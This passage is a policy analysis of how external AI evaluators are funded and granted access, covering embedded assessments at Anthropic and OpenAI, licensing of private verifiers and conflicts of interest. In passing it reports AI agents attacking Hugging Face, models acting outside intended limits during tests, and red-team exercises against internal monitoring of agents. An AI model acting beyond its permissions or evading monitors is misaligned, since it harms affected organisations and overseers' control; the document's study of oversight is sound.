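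Anthropic appears to have complied. It didn't give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model and said that only a set of US organisations had access. A larger budget or more compute for the institute could not have changed that.

The restriction seems to have been brief. On 12 October, Reuters (2026) cited a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had reversed the request. The same month, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. By November, UK AISI had also tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so it had regained access to at least OpenAI's newest model.

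Even a short delay can disrupt a pre-deployment evaluation. Seventeen days passed between Politico's story and the Telegraph's, and SecureBio's whole assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra took 18 days. An evaluator that gets a model 17 days late may have to drop its longest tests or finish them after release.

When asked about access, Narayan said he was confident that the institute could test the latest models. But he added, according to The Indian Express, that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The institute depends on the developers and, as the September request showed, on the US government for access to closed models before release.

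### The European approach

The European Union relies more on law than the UK and US, whose testers depend on voluntary agreements. Under the EU's AI Act, the European AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to a model, including its source code, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses.

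The AI Office uses both its own staff and outside specialists. Its staff supervise developers and decide what to do about the findings. In 2025 the Commission invited bids from contractors for technical help with risks such as weapons, hacking and loss of control. Using contractors lets the office start work before it has hired a full testing team.

The independent experts who carry out evaluations must not have ties to AI developers. This protects the results but could exclude some of the most experienced people, as could a ban on hiring former developer staff.

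The legal powers are also limited mainly to models on the European market, so a developer can keep a model from the AI Office by not offering it in Europe. The powers would probably not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic at first offered only to US organisations. The EU's approach therefore gives a public tester a stronger claim to models already on sale than to those awaiting release.

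## Paying private and nonprofit evaluators

Developers already let some private evaluators examine unreleased models from inside the company. Supporters of private testing argue that companies should pay to measure the risks they create, and that private bodies hire and buy faster than governments. They also argue that competition among evaluators improves their methods, and that testing reveals the most when it is done on the developer's own systems.

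### How strong the case for private testing is

It seems fair that developers should pay, since they profit from the models and could pass the cost on to customers. They can also afford it, since the leading companies have each raised tens of billions of dollars (CNBC, 2026), and IFP's full $84 million budget for CAISI is less than 1% of $10 billion. But a government could collect the same money through a levy and choose the evaluators itself, so making developers pay doesn't require private testing. The case for developer funding also leaves out tests that no developer would pay for, such as CAISI's study of security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

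Private bodies can raise money quickly. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, seven times what Congress gave CAISI for fiscal 2026. Developers can also move quickly when they want to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September to bring independent evaluators into the company. By 15 October six METR employees had Anthropic hardware and office space, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. By comparison, a new federally funded research centre would take about 18 months to set up.

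Hiring takes longer than fundraising, though, and METR still has only about a quarter as many technical staff as UK AISI. Governments can build large teams when they provide the money and relax their pay rules, so the argument from speed is mainly a criticism of how the US government hires.

The argument that competition improves testing methods has the least evidence. Competition improves methods only if the buyer can recognise good work and wants it, and a developer choosing its own evaluator may prefer one that is quick, cheap or lenient. Outsiders must also be able to compare results. OpenAI engaged four evaluators in November 2026 but gave each a different task, so their reports won't show which is best at finding problems. Having two evaluators test the same model for the same risk would be more informative.

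The argument for testing inside the developer is much stronger. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it. A model could also do harm while only the company's own staff are using it, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. And many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. An outsider with access only to the model can't find out whether the company monitors every place where the model runs, or what staff do when the monitoring raises an alarm.

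But government evaluators could also work inside a developer. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic itself compared METR's role to that of the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. Those inspectors work for the regulators, and a government tester could send its staff to a developer on the same terms.

### Four sources of money

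**Developers.** Anthropic pays one group of embedded evaluators directly. In September 2026 it announced that staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic said it was paying because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Pooled funding would come from several payers through a body that none of them controlled.

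This arrangement lets work begin at once, with staff from a large company. But Faculty's income from the work depends on the company it is assessing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor in this position has to wonder whether an unfavourable report will lose it future business. According to the marketing agency Stan Ventures, OpenAI has a policy of compensating outside assessors with funding or subsidised computing, and says the payment never depends on whether the results are favourable. That removes the most obvious incentive to please the developer, but an assessor may still want OpenAI to hire it again.

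Donors have committed $71 million to METR, which received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because donors may pay out commitments over several years. At IFP's figure of $350,000 per employee per year, $71 million would support a staff of 50 for about four years.

METR doesn't take money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers, although it uses free tokens from the companies. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR says independent funding has been crucial to its freedom to pursue the most promising research.

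Epoch AI depends far more on a single donor. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving awarded it $22.7 million, its largest grant so far. Coefficient Giving has provided about $48 million, or 96%, of the roughly $50 million in donations since 2022 for which Epoch AI publishes amounts. That total leaves out most donations below $70,000, but they are unlikely to change the share much. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, Epoch AI would probably have to shrink.

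A donor has less reason than a developer to want a favourable result, unless the donor also owns shares in AI companies. But donors can influence which risks evaluators study, though nobody elected them to. Longer grants and more donors would reduce evaluators' dependence on any one donor. Publishing the grant amounts, as Epoch AI does, at least lets readers judge how dependent an evaluator is.

Epoch AI also earns money from developers, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. It aims to charge them at least as much as industry consultants would, so that its donors don't subsidise them, and spends any profit mainly on public research. It also invests part of its funds in chip and AI companies, reasoning that these investments will do well when its work matters most. The investments give it a financial interest in the industry it measures, though spreading them across many companies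 makes it less dependent on any one.

Vals AI is a for-profit startup that measures how well models perform tasks in particular industries. It announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year. Its investors will expect a return, so it has to find customers who will pay for its results.

A law firm choosing between two models would lose money by picking the worse one, so it has good reason to pay for an accurate comparison. But it has little reason to pay for a test of whether either model could help someone make a biological weapon, because the harm would fall on everyone. Customers will therefore probably pay for tests of a model's usefulness before tests of its dangers. If developers become the main customers instead, the evaluator will have the same conflict of interest as one that a developer pays directly.

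An evaluator with shareholders could also sell itself to a developer. Thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four new evaluators, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, but a developer can still hire away its staff.

Governments pay some outside evaluators, which still hire staff under their own rules. UK AISI is one of METR's donors, and METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI systems. Epoch AI has advised the same office and the UK's technology department.

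Government contracts can restrict publication. Epoch AI prefers work it can release publicly but says this isn't always possible when it advises governments on sensitive topics. A government's contract with an evaluator also doesn't oblige developers to cooperate. The EU comes closest to solving this problem because it has the legal power to demand access.

### What came of the September pledges

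OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei's pledge by promising OpenAI's evaluators "employee-like access" too. In October Reuters reported that, in the negotiations that followed, both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared the findings could reveal trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

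On 15 October Anthropic announced the arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators*. The six METR employees have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. UA.News reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

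Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Because METR doesn't take money from AI companies, its donors pay for the team, while Anthropic provides the equipment and office. At $350,000 per person, the team would cost METR about $2.1 million a year.

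Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

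OpenAI's programme started later and is narrower. OpenAI named its four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November. The table gives the main terms.

| Evaluator | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Finding out whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Code, data, training results and saved versions, for agreed models and periods | Two reports, from which OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
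| METR | Looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for success | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce (six weeks) | Judging the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and their unedited reasoning | A report that leaves out results on internal-only models |
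| Goodfire | Studying models' internals to find and fix faults during training | Internal models and systems | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce has published the most detail about what each side provides. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, neither Transluce nor its staff accept payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access as the work proceeds, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

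Transluce will also give an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes there. The committee has authority over OpenAI, and its members will be the only readers outside the working teams who can check whether the redactions hide something important. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a longer assessment in early 2027.

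Apollo Research faces more restrictions on interviews. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may also withhold material because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its right to explain these limits publicly an essential part of the deal.

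Many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the evaluators investigate. thezvi welcomes the four projects but notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

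OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said evaluators could ask to speak to other employees. But the critics are right that this isn't employee-like access, and Transluce says the same of its own pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December, researchers at Nightingale had warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

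Employees may also hesitate to tell evaluators about problems. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, the case may make other employees less willing to talk.

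METR's two agreements show that financial independence doesn't guarantee access. METR refuses money from both Anthropic and OpenAI. It can examine a wide range of Anthropic's internal systems, but only one training run at OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR proposed, though the two have provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

### The White House accord

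The White House accord of 29 September encourages each company that signed it to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro.

This clause requires very little of the companies. The accord is 308 words long, and the White House hasn't explained how it will monitor compliance, according to the AP. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the nonprofit AI Now, told the AP that voluntary commitments under President Biden had included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports, which the accord lacks. The accord also doesn't specify who should pay the evaluators or how much access they should have. A company could apparently satisfy the clause by using a consultancy that it pays and supervises closely, or a nonprofit that covers its own costs and publishes freely.

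### Licensed private verifiers

Some lawmakers want the government to license private evaluators, so that developers can't simply hire whoever suits them. In June 2025 the policy nonprofit Fathom proposed a marketplace of independent verification organisations (IVOs), which would judge whether developers meet set safety criteria. In outline, such a marketplace would work like this:

1. **Licence.** An evaluator applies to the government, which checks that it is competent and independent.
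2. **Criteria.** The government settles what a developer has to show, such as adequate protection against misuse for biological weapons. The IVO chooses or designs tests to find out whether the developer has done so.
3. **Choice of verifier.** The developer picks one of the licensed IVOs.
4. **Payment.** The developer pays the IVO's fee.
5. **Loss of licence.** The government withdraws the licence of an IVO that does careless or dishonest work.

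If developers can choose their IVO, IVOs may compete by being lenient, because developers have a commercial reason to hire one that approves nearly everything over one that often finds faults. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, says government oversight is needed because evaluators that depend on AI companies for revenue would otherwise have a reason to "start rubber-stamping stuff".

The threat of losing a licence would counter this only if the government could recognise a bad verification. For example, its own testers could repeat a sample of each IVO's work. If an IVO had found no dangerous hacking ability in a model, but the model broke into a test network on the government's first try, officials would have grounds to investigate. Private verification would therefore still need a capable public tester, though a smaller one than if the government ran every test.

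Who chooses the evaluator may matter even more than who pays. If the developer chooses, an IVO still wins work by being lenient, even when the government pays. Leniency wins no extra work if a public body assigns the IVO and the developer has to accept it, even when the developer pays. But the public body would have to know enough to match evaluators with models, and it could abuse its power by giving the work to favoured evaluators.

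IVOs are a main part of the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. Fathom helped draft some of the bill's language. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said he had met with one of the sponsors to express support for the IVO provision.

California has gone further than Congress. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which establishes what CNBC quotes as a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. A licence lets the state decide who is qualified to verify a model. A registry mainly lets the public see who the auditors are, and by itself would do little to stop a developer from choosing the most lenient one.

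Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards IVOs, and Massachusetts is considering independent safety evaluations more broadly. Anthropic backed both California bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them. OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement, which would mean developers didn't have to satisfy different verifiers in different states. The companies' support makes the laws easier to pass, but it may mean the companies don't expect verification to constrain them much.

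### Whether there are enough private evaluators

The most immediate problem with relying on private evaluators is that there are too few of them. Placing a team of six in each of the five companies that have agreements with CAISI would take 30 people, more than METR's entire technical staff. IFP estimates that they would cost only about $10.5 million a year, so the shortage of evaluators would be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

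Even six people may be too few for one company. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners who follow processes established over decades. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. Suzu Labs sells security services, but METR's own experience supports his view.

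When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated, spending six days in total at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, though they wrote that these agents' judgement was significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones concludes that the study was far from complete. AI may help small teams cover more ground, but people still have to check its work.

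New money should enlarge the field. Freedman expects an "influx of capital", and Accenture can draw on a much larger workforce than any nonprofit. But people skilled in elicitation will probably stay scarce for a while, and government testers recruit from the same small group. This scarcity is a reason for both government and outside testers to share tests and avoid duplicating work.

Private evaluators also generally lack the clearances for classified tests, though they hardly need clearances to judge whether a developer's monitoring works. Some federally funded research centres hold clearances, but small nonprofits would struggle to get them, because a six-week assessment could end before a new employee's clearance was granted.

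Evaluators face security problems even when they don't handle classified material. METR reported two incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its publicly accessible systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. The models being tested can also be a danger. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had acted outside their intended limits during evaluations at two external testing partners. According to ITPro, misconfigurations by Irregular, a private company, led to incidents with models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Public testers make such mistakes too, as UK AISI did in July, but a small evaluator has fewer people to watch a test around the clock.

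## How a developer's support can influence a test

Evaluators of closed frontier models nearly always accept something from the developer, whether money, free tokens, office space or just access to the model. This support creates a conflict of interest. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) uses that term for any situation in which financial or other personal considerations could compromise a researcher's judgement. An evaluator can therefore have a conflict of interest and still do excellent work. Bias means that the evaluator's judgement has shifted, and proving it requires evidence about the work, such as milder findings on models whose developers pay the evaluator.

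Treating every conflict of interest as proof of bias would mean rejecting almost all outside testing of closed models. Waiting for proof of bias would also be a mistake, because outsiders rarely see enough of a test to find any.

A developer can influence a test through fees, free tokens, access, the version of the model it supplies, its ability to see the evaluator's questions, and its control over information and publication. Some of these can distort a result even if the evaluator is impartial. For example, an honest evaluator who unknowingly tests a weakened model will underestimate what the real one can do.

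### Fees and the hope of repeat work

A fee that depended on a good result would be close to a bribe. Apollo Research refuses such fees under its published rules, *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It also turns down grants and investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps anyone with a financial interest in a developer off evaluations of that developer. But it generally asks clients for a fair market fee, because it thinks the field needs properly paid evaluators to grow. METR accepts no payment for evaluations, and according to CNBC, it wasn't paid for investigating the Hugging Face attack either.

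Under Apollo's rules, no fee depends on a test's result, but the rules can't remove the hope of another contract. If an evaluator charges $500,000 per test and a developer releases four models a year, the evaluator has $2 million a year at stake. It could protect that income without falsifying anything, by softening its wording or dropping a line of enquiry that was going badly for the developer.

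One warning sign would be an evaluator that gets much of its income from one developer and reports fewer problems with that developer's models than other evaluators do. Another would be a developer that stops hiring evaluators after they write critical reports. Outsiders can look for these patterns only if they know who paid whom and how much.

### Free tokens

An evaluator that has planned months of work around free tokens has a reason not to annoy the developer that provides them. A small token allowance can also directly lower a model's score, as UK AISI's hacking tests showed, so a developer could make its model look less dangerous by providing fewer tokens. Signs of such influence would be runs that hit the token limit while the model was still making progress, or an allowance that shrank after a critical report.

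METR is a good case for judging how much free tokens matter because it has cut most of its other financial ties to developers. It takes no money from AI companies but acknowledges using "significant free tokens" from them for evaluations, research and engineering. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that have provided access and tokens.

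In an earlier fundraising post, METR said it was open to donations from developers' employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. In the same post, METR admitted that it was "not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave employee donations and free model access as examples. It now refuses any donation made by a frontier company's employees or at their direction, but it still accepts free model access. By its own account, that access is one of the conflicts that its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing or disclosing.

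A sceptic could argue that free tokens are equivalent to cash. METR would refuse $1 million from OpenAI to buy tokens, yet $1 million worth of free tokens would save it the same amount. METR could reply that it can't pay salaries with tokens, and that the tokens it uses to test a developer's model mainly benefit the public. This is a good answer for tokens tied to a particular evaluation, but a weaker one for tokens METR uses for its own research and engineering, because those cover costs its donors would otherwise have to pay. Several developers have given METR free access for research even when it wasn't evaluating their models.

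METR could probably afford to pay for the tokens it uses in tests. In 2025 it published six evaluation reports produced in partnership with developers. Six test campaigns as large as the earlier $1.1 million example would cost just under $7 million, about a tenth of the $71 million that donors committed in 2026. This estimate is rough, because research and engineering would add to the cost and METR's funding page doesn't give the value of its free tokens.

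Even if METR paid for its tokens, it would still depend on developers for access to unreleased models, which have no list price and no ordinary customers. That dependence is a bigger problem than the free tokens METR receives, because a developer that wanted to punish METR could do far more damage by withholding its next model than by charging for tokens.

### Access that developers can narrow or withdraw

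METR lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. It worked with the developer on 12 of them, all about models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The three reports without company involvement covered Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. METR can test a released model without the developer's help, but it had that help in all its listed evaluations of leading American models.

A developer can narrow or delay an evaluator's access, or offer its next model to an evaluator it finds easier to deal with. It may not have to threaten any of this, since evaluators can work out for themselves that they might lose access or future work if they publish a critical report.

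Developers can also leave a project before the public learns anything. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start operating without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company could quit without public notice until it had approved the use of its confidential information. METR prepared a private report for each company before asking for that approval. A company that disliked its report could apparently have quit, and the results from the remaining companies would then have made the industry look safer than it was.

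Developers have real secrets to protect, so narrow access isn't proof of bad faith. A Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, describes disagreements inside OpenAI before METR investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, worried that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI eventually allowed a limited inquiry.

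The timing of a change in access is more revealing, especially if a developer cuts access or switches evaluators soon after a damaging report. OpenAI's treatment of METR doesn't clearly fit this pattern. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, published in August 2026, helped set off a national debate about AI safety. But on 22 October METR was still able to publish the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system. METR's *Updates* reports that the pair found several new vulnerabilities. In November OpenAI signed another agreement with METR, though it was narrower than METR had proposed.

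### The model version and its settings

METR's first test of an OpenAI model shows how the choice of version can limit a result. In 2023, when METR was still part of the Alignment Research Center, it tested early versions of GPT-4 before release. OpenAI didn't provide the final version or let the evaluators retrain the model. The released version could take in more text at once and was better at solving problems, both of which could affect the abilities METR was looking for. OpenAI acknowledged these limits in its safety report for GPT-4, saying in a passage METR quotes that a reliable judgement would require evaluators to test the final version and retrain the model themselves.

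Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before its release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra, so they may have an innocent reason for supplying an early version. But a developer could also use its control over the version to get a better result. It could make the model look less capable by limiting how long the model reasons or leaving out a useful tool. In a test of safeguards, it could supply a version with stronger protections than customers would get.

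Outsiders can check for this after release by repeating the test on the public product. It would be suspicious if the public model did much better on the same tasks with the same tools and token budget, or if an attack that had failed before release worked afterward. The developer would then have to explain what had changed, though neither result would prove that it had misled anyone.

### The evaluator's questions and logs

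A developer that sees the evaluator's questions could train later models on them, which would raise their scores without improving their performance on other tasks as much. In a safety test, it could teach the model to refuse the exact requests the evaluator uses. The developer can also learn from the logs which risks the evaluator is investigating and prepare a response before the report appears. A much lower score on new questions of similar difficulty, or on reworded versions of the old ones, would suggest that a model had learned the test.

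The dispute over FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult unpublished mathematics problems, involved both this concern and undisclosed funding. According to Fortune (2025), earlier models had solved less than 2% of the problems when OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved just over 25%. OpenAI had funded the benchmark's development, but Epoch AI didn't disclose this until around the time of the o3 announcement in December 2024.

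A contractor for Epoch AI argued in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that Epoch AI should have disclosed the funding and that people working on a benchmark should know beforehand whether it might be used to improve AI models. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed problems. The post claimed that they didn't know about OpenAI's role even after the o3 announcement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Carina Hong, a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, said six contributors had told her they would have reconsidered taking part if they had known about OpenAI's privileged access, according to AiNews.

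Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, admitted that it had been a mistake not to be more open. He said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. Epoch AI added in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had received OpenAI's permission before the announcement, but had not explained at that point who owned the problems or could see them. It promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part.

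OpenAI had access to "much but not all" of the benchmark's data. The complaint was about secrecy, and it didn't show that OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems or that the score was wrong. But because the disclosure came late, people had relied on false information about the benchmark. As the LessWrong post pointed out, a November 2024 news article had said that the questions were unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them.

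Epoch AI now publishes a list of its larger commercial projects. The list includes OpenAI's support for the original FrontierMath benchmark and for two more FrontierMath projects in 2026: an audit of the benchmark's data and a tool for checking solutions to open problems. Publishing the list makes Epoch more open about this work. The list also shows that an evaluator can realistically hope for repeat work from a developer.

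### Control over information and publication

Evaluators often depend on the developer for facts that no test of the model can reveal, such as how the company monitors its own agents. In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. For many claims, METR had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith. It warned that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to manipulate the review.

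A developer can also control what the public learns from a test. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under confidentiality agreements that gave it no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. METR said people shouldn't regard this work as an audit.

By 2026 METR had much more freedom. None of the four companies in its pilot risk assessment could veto the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication but didn't ask for their approval. The companies could still remove or anonymise confidential information about themselves, and METR disclosed only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. As a result, the report left out several interesting supporting details without notice to readers.

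METR also admitted that its need for good working relationships had affected how it designed the pilot and which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions. Good editors also cut weak and irrelevant claims, but METR's explanation suggests that it held criticism to a stricter standard because it wanted to keep working with the companies. Leaving out comparisons was a bigger loss, because a government or customer may need to know which developer has the weakest protections.

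Developers can also influence a report by fixing problems before it is published. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, in its principles for outside assessors, asks for time to fix what they find before publication. This delay is sensible when attackers could exploit a security flaw. But if the final report describes only the repaired system, readers may never learn how unsafe the system was while people were using it. Unexplained delays, unmarked redactions and reports that never appear are reasons for suspicion.

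### OpenAI's dismissal of three employees

Evaluators working inside a company also need its employees to talk to them freely. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, may make such conversations harder. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October 2026.

OpenAI had been looking for the source of a leak. On 1 September The Information had published an article claiming that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. According to Hindustan Times, investigators suspected that the three had passed secrets about model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation. The investigators asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing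 messages with Greenblatt. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and the three deny sharing any outside the company.

The three employees describe being given different reasons for their dismissal, as Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports.

| Employee | Reason the employee says OpenAI gave | Employee's response |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | How he had communicated with METR | Talking to METR was part of his job |
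| Mikita Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He never shared company secrets |
| Jasmine Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, she had asked for its removal, and she reported the mistake within minutes |

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. In a post quoted by The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said he believed the company had really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

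OpenAI rejects these accounts. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. They said the investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the employees described in their public letter. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the use of Signal, an unapproved messaging app, was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that the company didn't object to Wang's access to the email account in itself.

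The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI hasn't said what the further breach was. It says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is normal, and any company would investigate a suspected leak of its model designs. But as Understanding AI points out, if OpenAI had wanted to punish contact with evaluators, it would have had good reason to give a different explanation.

Even justified dismissals could make evaluations less informative if employees can't tell which conversations are safe. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to outside groups, while OpenAI says many of its researchers work productively with such groups. Balesni feared that the company would use the case as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), but OpenAI signed its new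 agreement with METR the following month.

OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research lets OpenAI choose which employees Apollo may interview, and it also restricts conversations that employees start. If an employee contacts Apollo without OpenAI's advance approval, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio. That could discourage the employees who most want to report a problem. If almost nobody outside the approved group spoke to Apollo, it would be a sign that the rules were preventing information from reaching the evaluators.

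### The defence of developer support

The strongest defence of developer support is that many tests couldn't happen without it. This is clearly true of tests that need unreleased closed models or information about a company's internal safeguards. METR couldn't have done its pilot assessment without access to the companies' most capable internal models, and it says company staff put substantial effort into making the process work. But an evaluator that needs access doesn't necessarily need a fee or free tokens. METR could probably buy its own tokens for released models, and at least some evaluators can get donors to pay their staff. A small academic group without donors, though, may not realistically be able to run a long agent test without free tokens.

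Defenders also argue that developers benefit from credible results. A developer that wants to reassure customers or the government gains little from an evaluator widely seen as lenient. It can also use a tough test to find faults before attackers do. METR employees have found new vulnerabilities in the internal monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI, and METR published summaries of both exercises. This argument is strongest for flaws the developer can fix quickly, and weaker when a finding could delay a profitable release or make a rival look safer. It also assumes that outsiders can tell a rigorous test from a lenient one, which takes more detail than many reports give.

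Disclosure can help with the remaining problem by letting readers discount a result, if they know what the developer provided and can check it themselves. For example, if they learn that a developer paid for a test of a released model, they can ask another evaluator to repeat the test. Disclosure has to come before people rely on the result, but in the FrontierMath case it came too late for the contributors.

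Disclosure is also much less useful for omissions. METR was unusually open about leaving out some unflattering claims, but readers still don't know what those claims were or which companies they concerned. They can trust the report a little less, but they can't correct for what is missing. Disclosing that a test used the wrong model version doesn't correct the result either, because readers can't calculate how the right version would have performed.

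### How much direct evidence there is

There is very little direct evidence that a developer's support has changed the result of an AI test. None of the cases above shows money, tokens or access changing a score or an evaluator's main conclusion. The FrontierMath dispute established that there was secret funding and privileged access, but not that any score was false. In the GPT-4 test, OpenAI's choice of versions limited what the evaluators could conclude, but this doesn't show that OpenAI was trying to hide anything. The dismissals may discourage employees from talking to evaluators, but nobody has linked them to a changed finding.

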